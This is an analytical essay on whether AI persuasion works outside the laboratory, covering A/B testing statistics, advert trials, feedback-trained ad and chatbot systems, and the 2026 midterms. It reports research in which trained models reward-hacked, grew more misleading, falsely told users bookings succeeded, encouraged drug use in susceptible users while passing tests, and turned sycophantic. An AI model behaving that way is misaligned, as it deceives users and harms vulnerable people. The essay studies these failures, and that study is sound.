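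An ordinary A/B test keeps showing people the weaker versions until it ends. A *bandit algorithm* shifts traffic during the test to the versions that are doing better. If one headline gets 30 clicks from its first 1,000 viewers and another gets 10 from the same number, the algorithm might show the first to most new visitors. It would still show the second to a few, in case its poor start was bad luck.

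### How much better the winner is

Suppose a persuader tests *n* messages. Their true effects have a standard deviation of *t*, and the test measures each effect with a random error whose standard deviation is *s*. If both follow bell curves, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(*t*² + *s*²).

Let *m*(*n*) be how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies, on average. For ten draws it is about 1.54. The winning message's measured lead over the average message therefore averages *m*(*n*) × √(*t*² + *s*²).

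Only part of this lead is real, because the message that comes first has usually had good luck as well as a good effect. On average, the real part is the share of the measured variation that comes from true differences, which is *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²). Multiplying the measured lead by this share gives

winner's expected true lead = *m*(*n*) × *t*² / √(*t*² + *s*²)

With ten messages and *t* and *s* both at 1 percentage point, the winner appears 2.2 points better than the average message but is really 1.1 points better. This tendency for winners to look better than they are is called the *winner's curse*.

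The table extends the example to more messages. In the middle two columns, each message gets as large an audience as in the example. In the last column, the total audience stays the size used for ten messages, so the persuader splits it among more messages and the measurement error grows.

| Messages tested | Measured lead (pp) | True lead (pp) | True lead with a fixed total audience (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
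| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

A language model can write a thousand messages for almost nothing, but the persuader still needs enough people to test them on. With a fixed audience, testing a thousand messages is worse than testing two, because fewer people see each message. The low cost of writing therefore helps most when the persuader already reaches millions of people, as large platforms and phishing operations do.

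In Upworthy's tests, luck could make a package look noticeably better than it was. The average package had about 3,600 views and a click rate of 1.5%, so chance alone would typically move its measured rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If five packages in a test were equally good, the winner would still appear about 16% better than average.

The same problem occurs when people pay attention only to statistically significant results, because in a small test an effect has to look large to reach significance. A 2023 marketing paper reported that rounding the corners of buttons on a website raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with about two to three million users each in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025). They found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which they could distinguish from zero.

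### What a test of one message measures

When a researcher writes and tests a single message, the expected result is the average effect of the messages the researcher might have written. A persuader who tests ten and keeps the best will use one that is better than average. Chatbot tests have the same limitation. Testing one set of instructions measures their average effect across many different conversations, but not the effect of the best instructions a persuader could find.

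A study that compares several sets of instructions and highlights the best makes the opposite error by overstating that set's effect. In the second petition experiment, the most successful of the eight strategies beat the overall result by four points. Chance probably accounts for about a third of the variation between strategies, so only about 2.7 points of that lead are likely to be real. Researchers can avoid this problem by using half of their participants to identify the best strategy and the other half to measure its effect.

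### How much campaign adverts differ

Testing is more valuable when the messages' true effects vary more. The best evidence for political adverts is in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which analyses 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns commissioned from the testing company Swayable. The campaigns tested 617 video adverts on more than 500,000 people. In each experiment, some people watched an advert and others watched a public service announcement, and then they all said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

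The researchers had access to every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures. They estimated how much the true effects varied by subtracting the variation expected from chance from the variation in the measured effects.

| Elections | Average effect on stated vote (pp) | Standard deviation of true effects (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
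| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the figure of 1.4, correcting the article's 1.5. On average, the standard deviation of the adverts' effects is about half the average effect, so an advert can easily be 50% better or worse than a typical one.

Campaigns would not need to test adverts if they could tell good ones from bad ones by looking at them. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants rate adverts on features such as tone, emotion, use of facts and who delivered the message, then made 39 comparisons to see whether a feature predicted an advert's effect consistently from one set of elections to another. Features that worked in 2018 often didn't work in 2020. The only relationship that held up was that "pushier" adverts made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 elections, though they did not consistently lead more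 people to say they would vote for the candidate.

Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate the value of testing adverts. They assumed television advertising normally costs $200 per vote, an extra advert costs $15,000 to make, and each survey participant costs $2.50. In one example in their appendix, a Senate campaign with $1 million for advertising makes six adverts, tests them on 20,000 people and runs the winner. The extra adverts and the test cost $125,000 and gain the campaign about 1,500 more votes, at a cost of $83 each.

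Without testing, $1 million would buy about 5,000 votes at these prices, so the winner is about 30% more effective than an average advert. If the campaign could measure the effects perfectly, the formula above would give about 65%. AI could also make testing cheaper, because $75,000 of the $125,000 pays for making the extra adverts. If AI could make equally good and varied adverts for free, the cost would fall to about $33 per extra vote.

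Large campaigns gain more from testing because they show the best message to more people and can afford better tests. In the simulations, a campaign with $5 million gains about 15,200 votes from testing, compared with about 1,600 for one with $1 million. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

Many campaigns already test their adverts. The testing company Swayable worked on 20 of the 36 closest House races in 2022, up from six of 30 in 2018, and Semafor reports that its commercial clients include Amazon and Meta. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* recommends looking at the top 10% of adverts on each issue instead of the average, and concludes that the best messages can persuade people on any topic. But some adverts will score highest by chance even if all are equally good, so unless Swayable corrected for this,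 the top 10% will look more persuasive than they are.

### From survey effects to votes

All these effects are changes in what people said straight after watching an advert. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that one viewing in a survey changes stated votes about 100 times as much as one showing on television changes real votes, with estimates ranging from 60 to 130. These estimates rely on other researchers' measurements of the effects of television advertising, and most also assume that reaching a voter costs about six cents.

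This suggests that about 1% of the survey effect remains. Chen and colleagues assumed the same figure for YouTube adverts, although it was the lowest estimate any of their experts gave. The assumption now looks less extreme, at least for advertising, but it isn't evidence of how much of a chatbot's effect would remain.

For political adverts, the survey setting distorts results far more than testing only one message does. Even with perfect measurement, the best of ten adverts would be only about 80% more effective than the average one. A survey test of a single advert might therefore understate the effect of the best of ten by a factor of up to 1.8, but overstate the advert's effect on real votes by a factor of about 100.

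Testing is worth much more when messages differ more in how well they work. In the phishing exercises at the San Diego health care organisation, click rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the story. A fraudster who tries several stories and keeps the best could do many times better than one who uses an average story.

### When a few winners bring most of the gain

The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. If a few messages are far better than the rest, testing many messages produces a much larger gain than the formula predicts. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied this possibility in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, using tests of changes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

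An earlier version, *A/B Testing* (2018), describes about 1,500 tests, averaging nearly 20 million users each. The main outcome was a measure of how often users' searches succeeded. Most changes made almost no difference, and the measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%. But the best change improved the outcome by 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations above the average. If the effects had followed a bell curve, the best of 1,500 would usually be between three and four standard deviations above the average.

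The top 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of the gains, according to the published paper quoted in the blog post *The inequality of A/B testing*. Azevedo and colleagues also report extremely successful ideas in tests at Facebook and eBay.

When gains are this uneven, it can be better to test many ideas on smaller audiences, because even a fairly small test will detect a very large gain. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that Bing could have gained about 18% more by running 20% more tests with fewer users in each.

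The 55% effect of rounded buttons is less convincing than Bing's best result because it was only about twice its measurement error. Bing's best result was at least 15 times its error, so it was very unlikely to be luck.

Most commercial tests find small improvements, but these can add up over repeated testing. Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of tests, say the typical gain is below 1%. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search results over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total, and the average successful test added 0.3%.

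These were changes to websites, not attempts to change people's minds, so I would not assume that persuasive messages produce such extreme winners. Hewitt and colleagues assumed a bell curve in their simulations and found only moderate differences between adverts. If a few rare messages are far more persuasive than the rest, a laboratory test of a handful would probably miss them.

### Why nudges shrank in government trials

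A *nudge* is a small change in how people encounter a choice, such as a reminder or a reworded letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", which test nudges for governments. Those 126 were all the trials the two units had run, including the unsuccessful ones, and they covered 23 million people.

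The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal studies and by 1.4 points in the government trials. This gap does not by itself show that nudges lose five sixths of their effect when governments use them on a large scale.

But DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the gap came from selection, because journals were more likely to publish successful trials and small samples made this bias worse. Differences between the nudges explained most of the rest. If we remove that 70%, the journal average falls to about 3.6 points, much closer to 1.4.

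The large AI persuasion experiments should be less affected by this problem, because they measured their average effects precisely and reported many conditions together. Dividing their results by six because of the nudge trials would be a mistake. The effects may still be smaller in ordinary use, but mainly for other reasons, such as people not paying attention.

Most forecasters expected larger effects than the nudge units found in the government trials, but DellaVigna and Linos report that nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated. This is a reason to ask people with practical experience, such as fraud investigators and campaign staff, for forecasts when judging what an AI persuasion result means, instead of relying only on researchers who run surveys.

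Organisations also don't always use what they learn. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) followed up 73 trials in American city departments and found that the departments adopted the tested nudge after only 27% of the trials. A fraudster or an advertiser who earns more from a better message has a stronger reason to use it than a city department does.

### Whether the same messages win in the field

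A campaign that tests adverts in surveys assumes that the best advert in the survey will also be among the best in the field. If the true effects in the two settings have a correlation of *r*, the survey winner's expected lead in the field is

*m*(*n*) × *t* / √(*t*² + *s*²) × *r* × standard deviation of true effects in the field

(Here *r* is a correlation, not the chance of engagement it stands for in the harm formula.) If the correlation is 1, the survey is a perfect guide apart from measurement error. At 0.5 the campaign gets half the benefit it would get at 1, and at zero it does no better than picking an advert at random.

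Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for a large set of political adverts. Hewitt and colleagues assume in their simulations that all adverts' effects shrink by the same proportion, which to their knowledge "has never been tested". They point out that this assumption could fail if some adverts have a strong immediate effect that fades and others have a weaker one that lasts.

A direct test would need an enormous sample. By the estimates above, one showing of an average television advert in a Senate race changes a candidate's vote share by about 0.015 percentage points, so an advert that is 50% more effective would add only another 0.0075 points. By Kohavi and colleagues' standard rule for sample size, detecting that difference would take about 700 million people per advert. Even if everyone saw the advert ten times and the effects added up, it would take about seven million. Votes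 are also secret, so researchers would have to rely on surveys or the results for whole areas.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Daniel O'Keefe, which found that the messages that persuade best in surveys also tend to have the largest effects on behaviour. They also cite a 2015 review by Alexander Coppock and Donald Green, which found strong agreement between laboratory and field results. But the petition experiments tested a few AI versions, and the ones that changed attitudes most did not clearly win more signatures.

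Rankings of messages by persuasiveness seem to last for a while within the same kind of test. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had tested policy adverts twice, six months apart, and found that the adverts that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time. But both tests were surveys, so this doesn't show whether the rankings hold outside surveys.

A message can also do best in a survey, where people have to watch it, but fail in the field because people skip it. Upworthy's tests had the opposite weakness, since they measured clicks but not whether the article changed anyone's mind. A fraudster who records which messages lead to payments is testing both whether people pay attention and whether they are persuaded. The fraudster can therefore find the message that works best on real victims even if laboratory rankings are useless, while a developer who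 relies on those rankings may guard against the wrong message.

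## Training models on people's responses

An A/B test chooses between existing messages. A company can also use people's responses to train the model that writes the next messages. Repeating this with the responses to each new round of messages creates an *optimisation loop*. The best-documented example of the training step comes from advertising, because platforms record every click.

### How Meta trained AdLlama

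Advertisers on Facebook can use a Meta tool called Text Generation. The advertiser types some text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and a language model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of an advert at once.

Meta's first models for its ad-writing tool learned by imitating examples from paid writers or a larger model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model, AdLlama, which learned from how Facebook users had responded to past adverts.

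Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts for the same advert, so Meta had records of adverts with the same image, title and target audience that differed only in their main text. The researchers kept texts with at least 2,000 views, paired those from the same advert and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (CTR) as better. This gave them about 7 million pairs. Comparing texts for the same advert matters because a restaurant's advert may get more clicks than an estate agent's for reasons unrelated to the wording.

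They then trained a reward model, which gives each text a score. The scores translate into predictions as follows:

chance that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded results as likely as possible.

On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, but luck also affects which text gets more clicks. If one text has a true click-through rate of 3.0% and the other 3.3%, and each has 2,000 views, the worse text will come out ahead about 29% of the time. Even a model that always picked the text with the higher true rate would therefore match the recorded results on only 71% of such pairs.

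The last step was *reinforcement learning*. The text generator rewrites an advert, the reward model scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring texts more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of

score(*x*, *y*) − β × drift − α × length(*y*)

Here *x* is the advertiser's text, *y* is the generator's version, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. Drift measures how far the generator has moved from the model it started as. If the generator is now ten times as likely to write a text as it was at the start, that text contributes the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Drift is the average of these contributions over the texts the generator now writes, and is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

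Without the drift penalty, the generator could learn to produce strange texts that score well only because they are unlike anything the reward model was trained on. The researchers added the length penalty because the generator tended to write too much.

Even with both penalties, the scores kept rising after the writing started getting irrelevant or repetitive. This is *reward hacking*, or exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of doing the task better. To avoid it, Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose which saved version of the generator to release.

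### AdLlama's ten-week test

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 variations of their adverts. The click-through rate was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1% for the others. This is a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03), with a confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%.

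Some of the increase may have come from the number of variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, although they made about the same number of adverts. Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so giving it more to choose from could raise the CTR even if the average text were no better.

Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal, so their test doesn't show that AdLlama increased sales. They also didn't measure whether the adverts became more deceptive or harmed anyone. Both groups of advertisers had an AI tool, so the test can't show a gain over human writers working alone.

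Meta also trained AdLlama only once, on past adverts, and did not feed the results of the model's own adverts back into training. The researchers suggest doing so as a next step.

### Loops that keep running

Meta has continually retrained its social chatbots, the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. For each new version, the team sampled users' conversations and paid people to choose the more engaging of two possible replies. The team then trained reward models on these choices, trained the new version to score well with those models, and compared it with the current version in a week-long A/B test.

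Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all.

Nie and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. People used the first 10.6% more than the second. Reward models went out of date quickly. In live chats, one trained on data up to September 2024 predicted people's choices in a late-December batch only 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while one also trained on the December data did so 67% of the time. Repeatedly retraining on new conversations can therefore achieve more than a single round of training like AdLlama's.

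Other companies run loops too. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day test, updating the model daily on what people clicked raised its click-through rate. *SalesLoop* (2026) used a loop to decide which potential customers sales staff should contact. Over 160 days, it increased successful sales by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another, although the 4.7% increase was only just statistically significant. This result shows that a company can automate the choice of whom to contact by learning from past sales, a task similar to fraudsters' filtering of victims.

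These systems are trained to increase clicks, sales or conversation rather than to change opinions. More conversation gives a chatbot more chances to persuade someone, but doesn't show that the chatbot has succeeded. Companies that profit from engagement can still have a motive to manipulate users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) notes that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they may benefit from discouraging users from leaving when they try to say goodbye.

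### What happens to honesty

A reward based only on clicks or sales does not penalise a model for false claims that increase them. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model that the Chinese company Baidu trained to write search adverts. The main reward was the chance, as predicted by a separate model, that someone would click and then do what the advertiser wanted, such as buy something.

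The researchers added rewards one at a time. With rewards only for length and format, the predicted success rate was 0.128%. Adding the reward for success raised it to 0.450%, but a quality score covering correctness, relevance and risky claims fell from 0.881 to 0.658. The predicted success rate fell to 0.320% after they also rewarded varied wording. Rewarding quality then raised the quality score to 0.935 but cut predicted success to 0.184%.

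The fall in quality doesn't measure only deception, because an advert can also lose points for being irrelevant. All these figures come from automatic scoring rather than customers. Still, they suggest that an advertiser who doesn't care about quality could gain a lot by leaving the quality reward out of training.

Baidu included honesty in what it optimised its adverts for and still made money. In a live test, the final system's success rate was 9.19% higher than an older model's, and 94% of its adverts passed the company's compliance check, compared with 73% before. Optimisation therefore need not make adverts less honest than the ones they replace, if the company also optimises for honesty.

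### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined the trade-off between success and honesty more directly, but with simulated audiences. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote two versions each of sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people who chose between the versions and explained their choices.

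The researchers trained Qwen and Llama to write more like the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's explanations. They then used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results of the second method.

| Task | Model | Audience preferring the trained model | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
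|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract makes the pattern look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are the percentage points by which the audience's preference for the trained model exceeded 50%, and nobody actually bought anything or voted. The rises in deception are percentage increases from low starting rates. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models.

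The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. When the researchers repeated the check on pitches Llama wrote before training, GPT-4o flagged anywhere from 18 to 26 of them, so the rise to about 27 may be noise. The rise in Qwen's misleading social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much clearer, but Llama's posts became more accurate.

The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they replaced biographies with facts such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

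El and Zou then showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This is close to the simulated figure, so the simulation predicted people's preferences well for this task. The result doesn't show that real customers reward deception, and El and Zou accept that real people may know enough to penalise invented claims.

### Learning to manipulate a few users

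Williams, Carroll and colleagues also used language models to simulate users in an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from these users, and found a kind of manipulation that ordinary tests would probably miss. One chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the ticket-booking tool had failed. Another, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

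In a further experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded this kind of encouragement. The therapy chatbot learned to recognise them from information about their lives and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before training.

As with fraud, an average over typical users could hide the harm. Even if the chatbot went from never encouraging susceptible users to always encouraging them, the average rate of encouragement across all users would rise by only two percentage points. Unlike a fraud syndicate, which sets out to find susceptible people, the chatbot had not been told to look for them.

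The obvious remedies did not work reliably. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began talking users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues instructed some of the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training can do if such people exist, but not how common they are or how often a real chatbot would harm them. The researchers argue that a similar trial with real users would be expensive and could be unethical.

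### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a milder form of the problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this reward, combined with other changes such as those to the model's use of memory and recent data, had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

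OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. After the release, OpenAI needed two days of monitoring use and feedback to see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the old version on the Monday.

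OpenAI's A/B tests did involve real people, but they measured whether people liked the answers, and people may like an answer that is bad for them. A longer or larger test of the same kind could have made OpenAI even more confident in the wrong decision.

Nie and colleagues, on Meta's chatbot team, found a similar flaw in thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained to earn them would learn to flatter. The team used the ratings only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward. But they still trained their chatbots to be engaging, and the qualities they tracked in the replies included emoji use and preachiness but not deception or users' wellbeing.

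### Whether a fixed test can anticipate a loop

A persuasion test measures what one model does under one set of instructions. If someone then trains that model on people's responses, the test result no longer describes the model in use. Small gains can also compound. If each round of training makes a message 5% more effective, 20 rounds make it more than two and a half times as effective, even though the improvement in any one round would be hard to detect in a test.

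Testing every new version would help only if the test included the people and situations the model had learned to exploit. The therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour depended on details about particular users. A model trained on the responses of millions of people can learn to match messages to people in ways no researcher would think to test, and a sample of a few thousand paid volunteers may include hardly anyone on whom those messages would work.

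Laboratory tests can imitate part of this process. In the *Science* experiments, using a reward model to choose replies made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive. That is a useful estimate of what one round can add, but it doesn't show how much a persuader could gain from many rounds.

There are good reasons to doubt that a loop would keep improving for long, though. One is that the most important responses are rare. By the sample-size rule that Kohavi and colleagues use, detecting a 10% improvement in a 3% click-through rate takes about 52,000 views of each version. If one recipient in 10,000 sends money, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 16 million recipients per version. A fraudster could still notice a message that doubled the payment rate after about 160,000 recipients per version, so noise mainly hides small improvements. A political campaign is worse off because it never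 sees how individuals vote.

Persuaders can train on a more common response instead, but they may then improve the wrong thing. One version of Meta's social chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, well above the usual range, yet its users engaged with it 2.9% less. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) similarly reports that training improved a recommendation system's reward scores but did not significantly increase engagement in a live test. A second version, which learned only from cases where the reward model seemed reliable, did increase engagement.

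Wang and colleagues point out that people respond less to an advert after seeing it repeatedly, so a persuader may have to keep finding new messages just to maintain its results.

Companies also limit how far they optimise for people's responses when doing so could hurt their business. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, although users had seemed to like it in the A/B tests, and Baidu accepted a lower predicted success rate to keep its adverts accurate and compliant. A fraudster has no reputation to protect or regulator to satisfy, so noisy feedback is probably the more important limit on a loop used for fraud.

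## Signs of AI persuasion in elections, influence operations and fraud losses

In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for signs that AI persuasion was working outside the laboratory and found almost none. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated adverts in that month's midterm elections and lost badly. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT attracted hardly any real readers. Tadepalli also sees plenty of bot accounts on Twitter, but no sign that they change anyone's mind. Campaigns, governments and fraudsters have had capable AI models for several years, so we might expect to see results by now if those models persuaded people as well in everyday life as they do in the laboratory.

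The argument covers only politics and social media. It leaves out fraud, where persuasion costs people money most directly and reported losses have been rising fast.

### The adverts in the 2026 midterms

The figures for AI adverts come from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising. Its staff look for AI disclaimers and AI visuals in adverts and follow up news reports. By May 2026 they had found 33 adverts, costing about $20 million. By early September they had found at least 164, costing just under $80 million, according to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The total reached $137 million by mid-October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a final figure of $187 million. Deck also reports that this is more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount,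 which implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000.

The true total for 2026 is probably higher. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 78% of the spending that the project had identified by September went on adverts without one. However, the count also includes adverts that campaigns merely enhanced with AI. The $187 million is also less than 3% of total advertising spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

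Most of these adverts used AI to make pictures, not arguments. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), reported that Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Campaigns have long tried to discredit candidates by association, and AI makes the footage easier to produce. Such adverts are short and can't answer a viewer's objections, unlike the long, fact-filled conversations in which AI out-persuaded the debaters. If the adverts failed, that would be very little evidence about whether such conversations would fail too.

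The chatbots that some campaigns sent by text message were much closer to the laboratory tests, but few voters replied to them.

The election results are also hard to interpret because AI adverts were only one of many differences between the parties. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas, was among the candidates opponents most often imitated in *deepfakes*, AI-made videos of people doing or saying things they never did. But Republicans also had the advantage in ordinary advertising. In the two weeks from 28 September, only 27% of the advertising money in that race supported the Democratic side, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Across all Senate races, advertising in those weeks totalled $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats. The Republican loss in Texas is therefore no more evidence that AI adverts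 don't work than that adverts in general don't work.

Some campaign professionals think the AI adverts achieved little. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists say campaigns are still learning how to use them. Their judgement deserves some weight, but they could not observe how the same voters would have behaved without the adverts. Javaid (2026) adds in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future adverts at very specific audiences. This may help less than they hope, because targeting added little in most of the experiments.

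The adverts may also have put some voters off. Democrats mostly avoided AI adverts and cited the Republican ones as evidence of a party that "doesn't care about the truth", in the words of a Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). An advert could persuade some viewers and still gain a campaign no votes overall if the backlash lost it as many votes as it won. Laboratory tests leave out this kind of backlash because no opponent gets to respond.

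### What the polls can reveal

Tadepalli's strongest evidence comes from the polls. He argues that if AI adverts had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans, who ran them. The polls would have missed part of that swing, so Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

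*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) finds a similar error. Democrats beat their polling averages for the final three weeks by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. However, Morris thinks pollsters mostly misjudged who would vote. In the September and October polls that Morris helps to run, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, and the projected result was a 14-point Democratic win. There was therefore no sign of a late swing to the Democrats among these voters. Republicans did about a point better than the polls suggested, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

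If Morris is right, the polling miss is mostly a mistake about turnout, and it provides little evidence about persuasion in either direction.

Another problem is that a poll already includes the effect of any advert people saw before answering it. The Wesleyan Media Project had counted $137 million of the $187 million by mid-October, around the time the final three weeks of polling began. So if the adverts worked, most of their effect should already have been in the polls, and only the later ones could have made Republicans do better than the polls suggested.

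Late spending also moved in different directions in different states. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) reports that pro-Republican spending dropped considerably in Georgia and North Carolina in late October. Those were two of the states where Democrats most outperformed their polls, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in North Carolina. Parties often cut spending in races they already expect to lose, so this too is weak evidence that Republican advertising had been working before the cuts.

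The main difficulty is that any plausible effect is small. If television adverts cost $200 per vote, as Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their simulations, $187 million would buy about 935,000 votes. But campaigns could have spent the same money on ordinary adverts, so the effect of AI is only the extra votes it wins. If AI made the adverts 20% more effective, which would be a substantial improvement, it would add 187,000 votes, or about 0.16% of the vote in an election with 120 million voters. Even if all the adverts helped Republicans and every extra vote came from someone who would otherwise have voted Democrat, the gap between the parties would change by only about 0.3 percentage points.

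In this example, Democrats would have beaten their polls by 3.8 points without AI and by 3.5 points with it. Nobody could tell from the election result alone which of these had happened.

Averaging over many races doesn't help much. If polling errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 5 points across races, the average miss over 22 Senate races would have a margin of error of about 2.1 points either way. Reducing that to 0.3 points would take more than 1,000 races, about twice as many as Americans hold for the House, the Senate and governorships in one midterm. But the errors are not independent, since Democrats beat their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined. Averaging over more races does not reduce an error they share, such as a wrong assumption about turnout.

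The election results rule out very large overall effects. If AI had shifted the votes of 30% of the electorate by 10 percentage points, as much as some laboratory conversations shift opinions, it would have changed each party's share of the vote by 3 points and the gap between them by 6, which analysts would probably have noticed. If only 1% of voters had the same conversations, the gap would change by 0.2 points and nobody would notice. The results therefore put an upper limit on AI's total effect (the number of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each), but not on its effect per person.

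### Influence operations that found no audience

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion, usually by people who hide who they are. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of impact. Tadepalli reports that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

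Ben Nimmo, an investigator of online propaganda who later joined OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020. It grades an operation by how far its material has spread.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further on any of them |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
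| 4 | Mainstream media, outside social platforms |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response or calls for violence |

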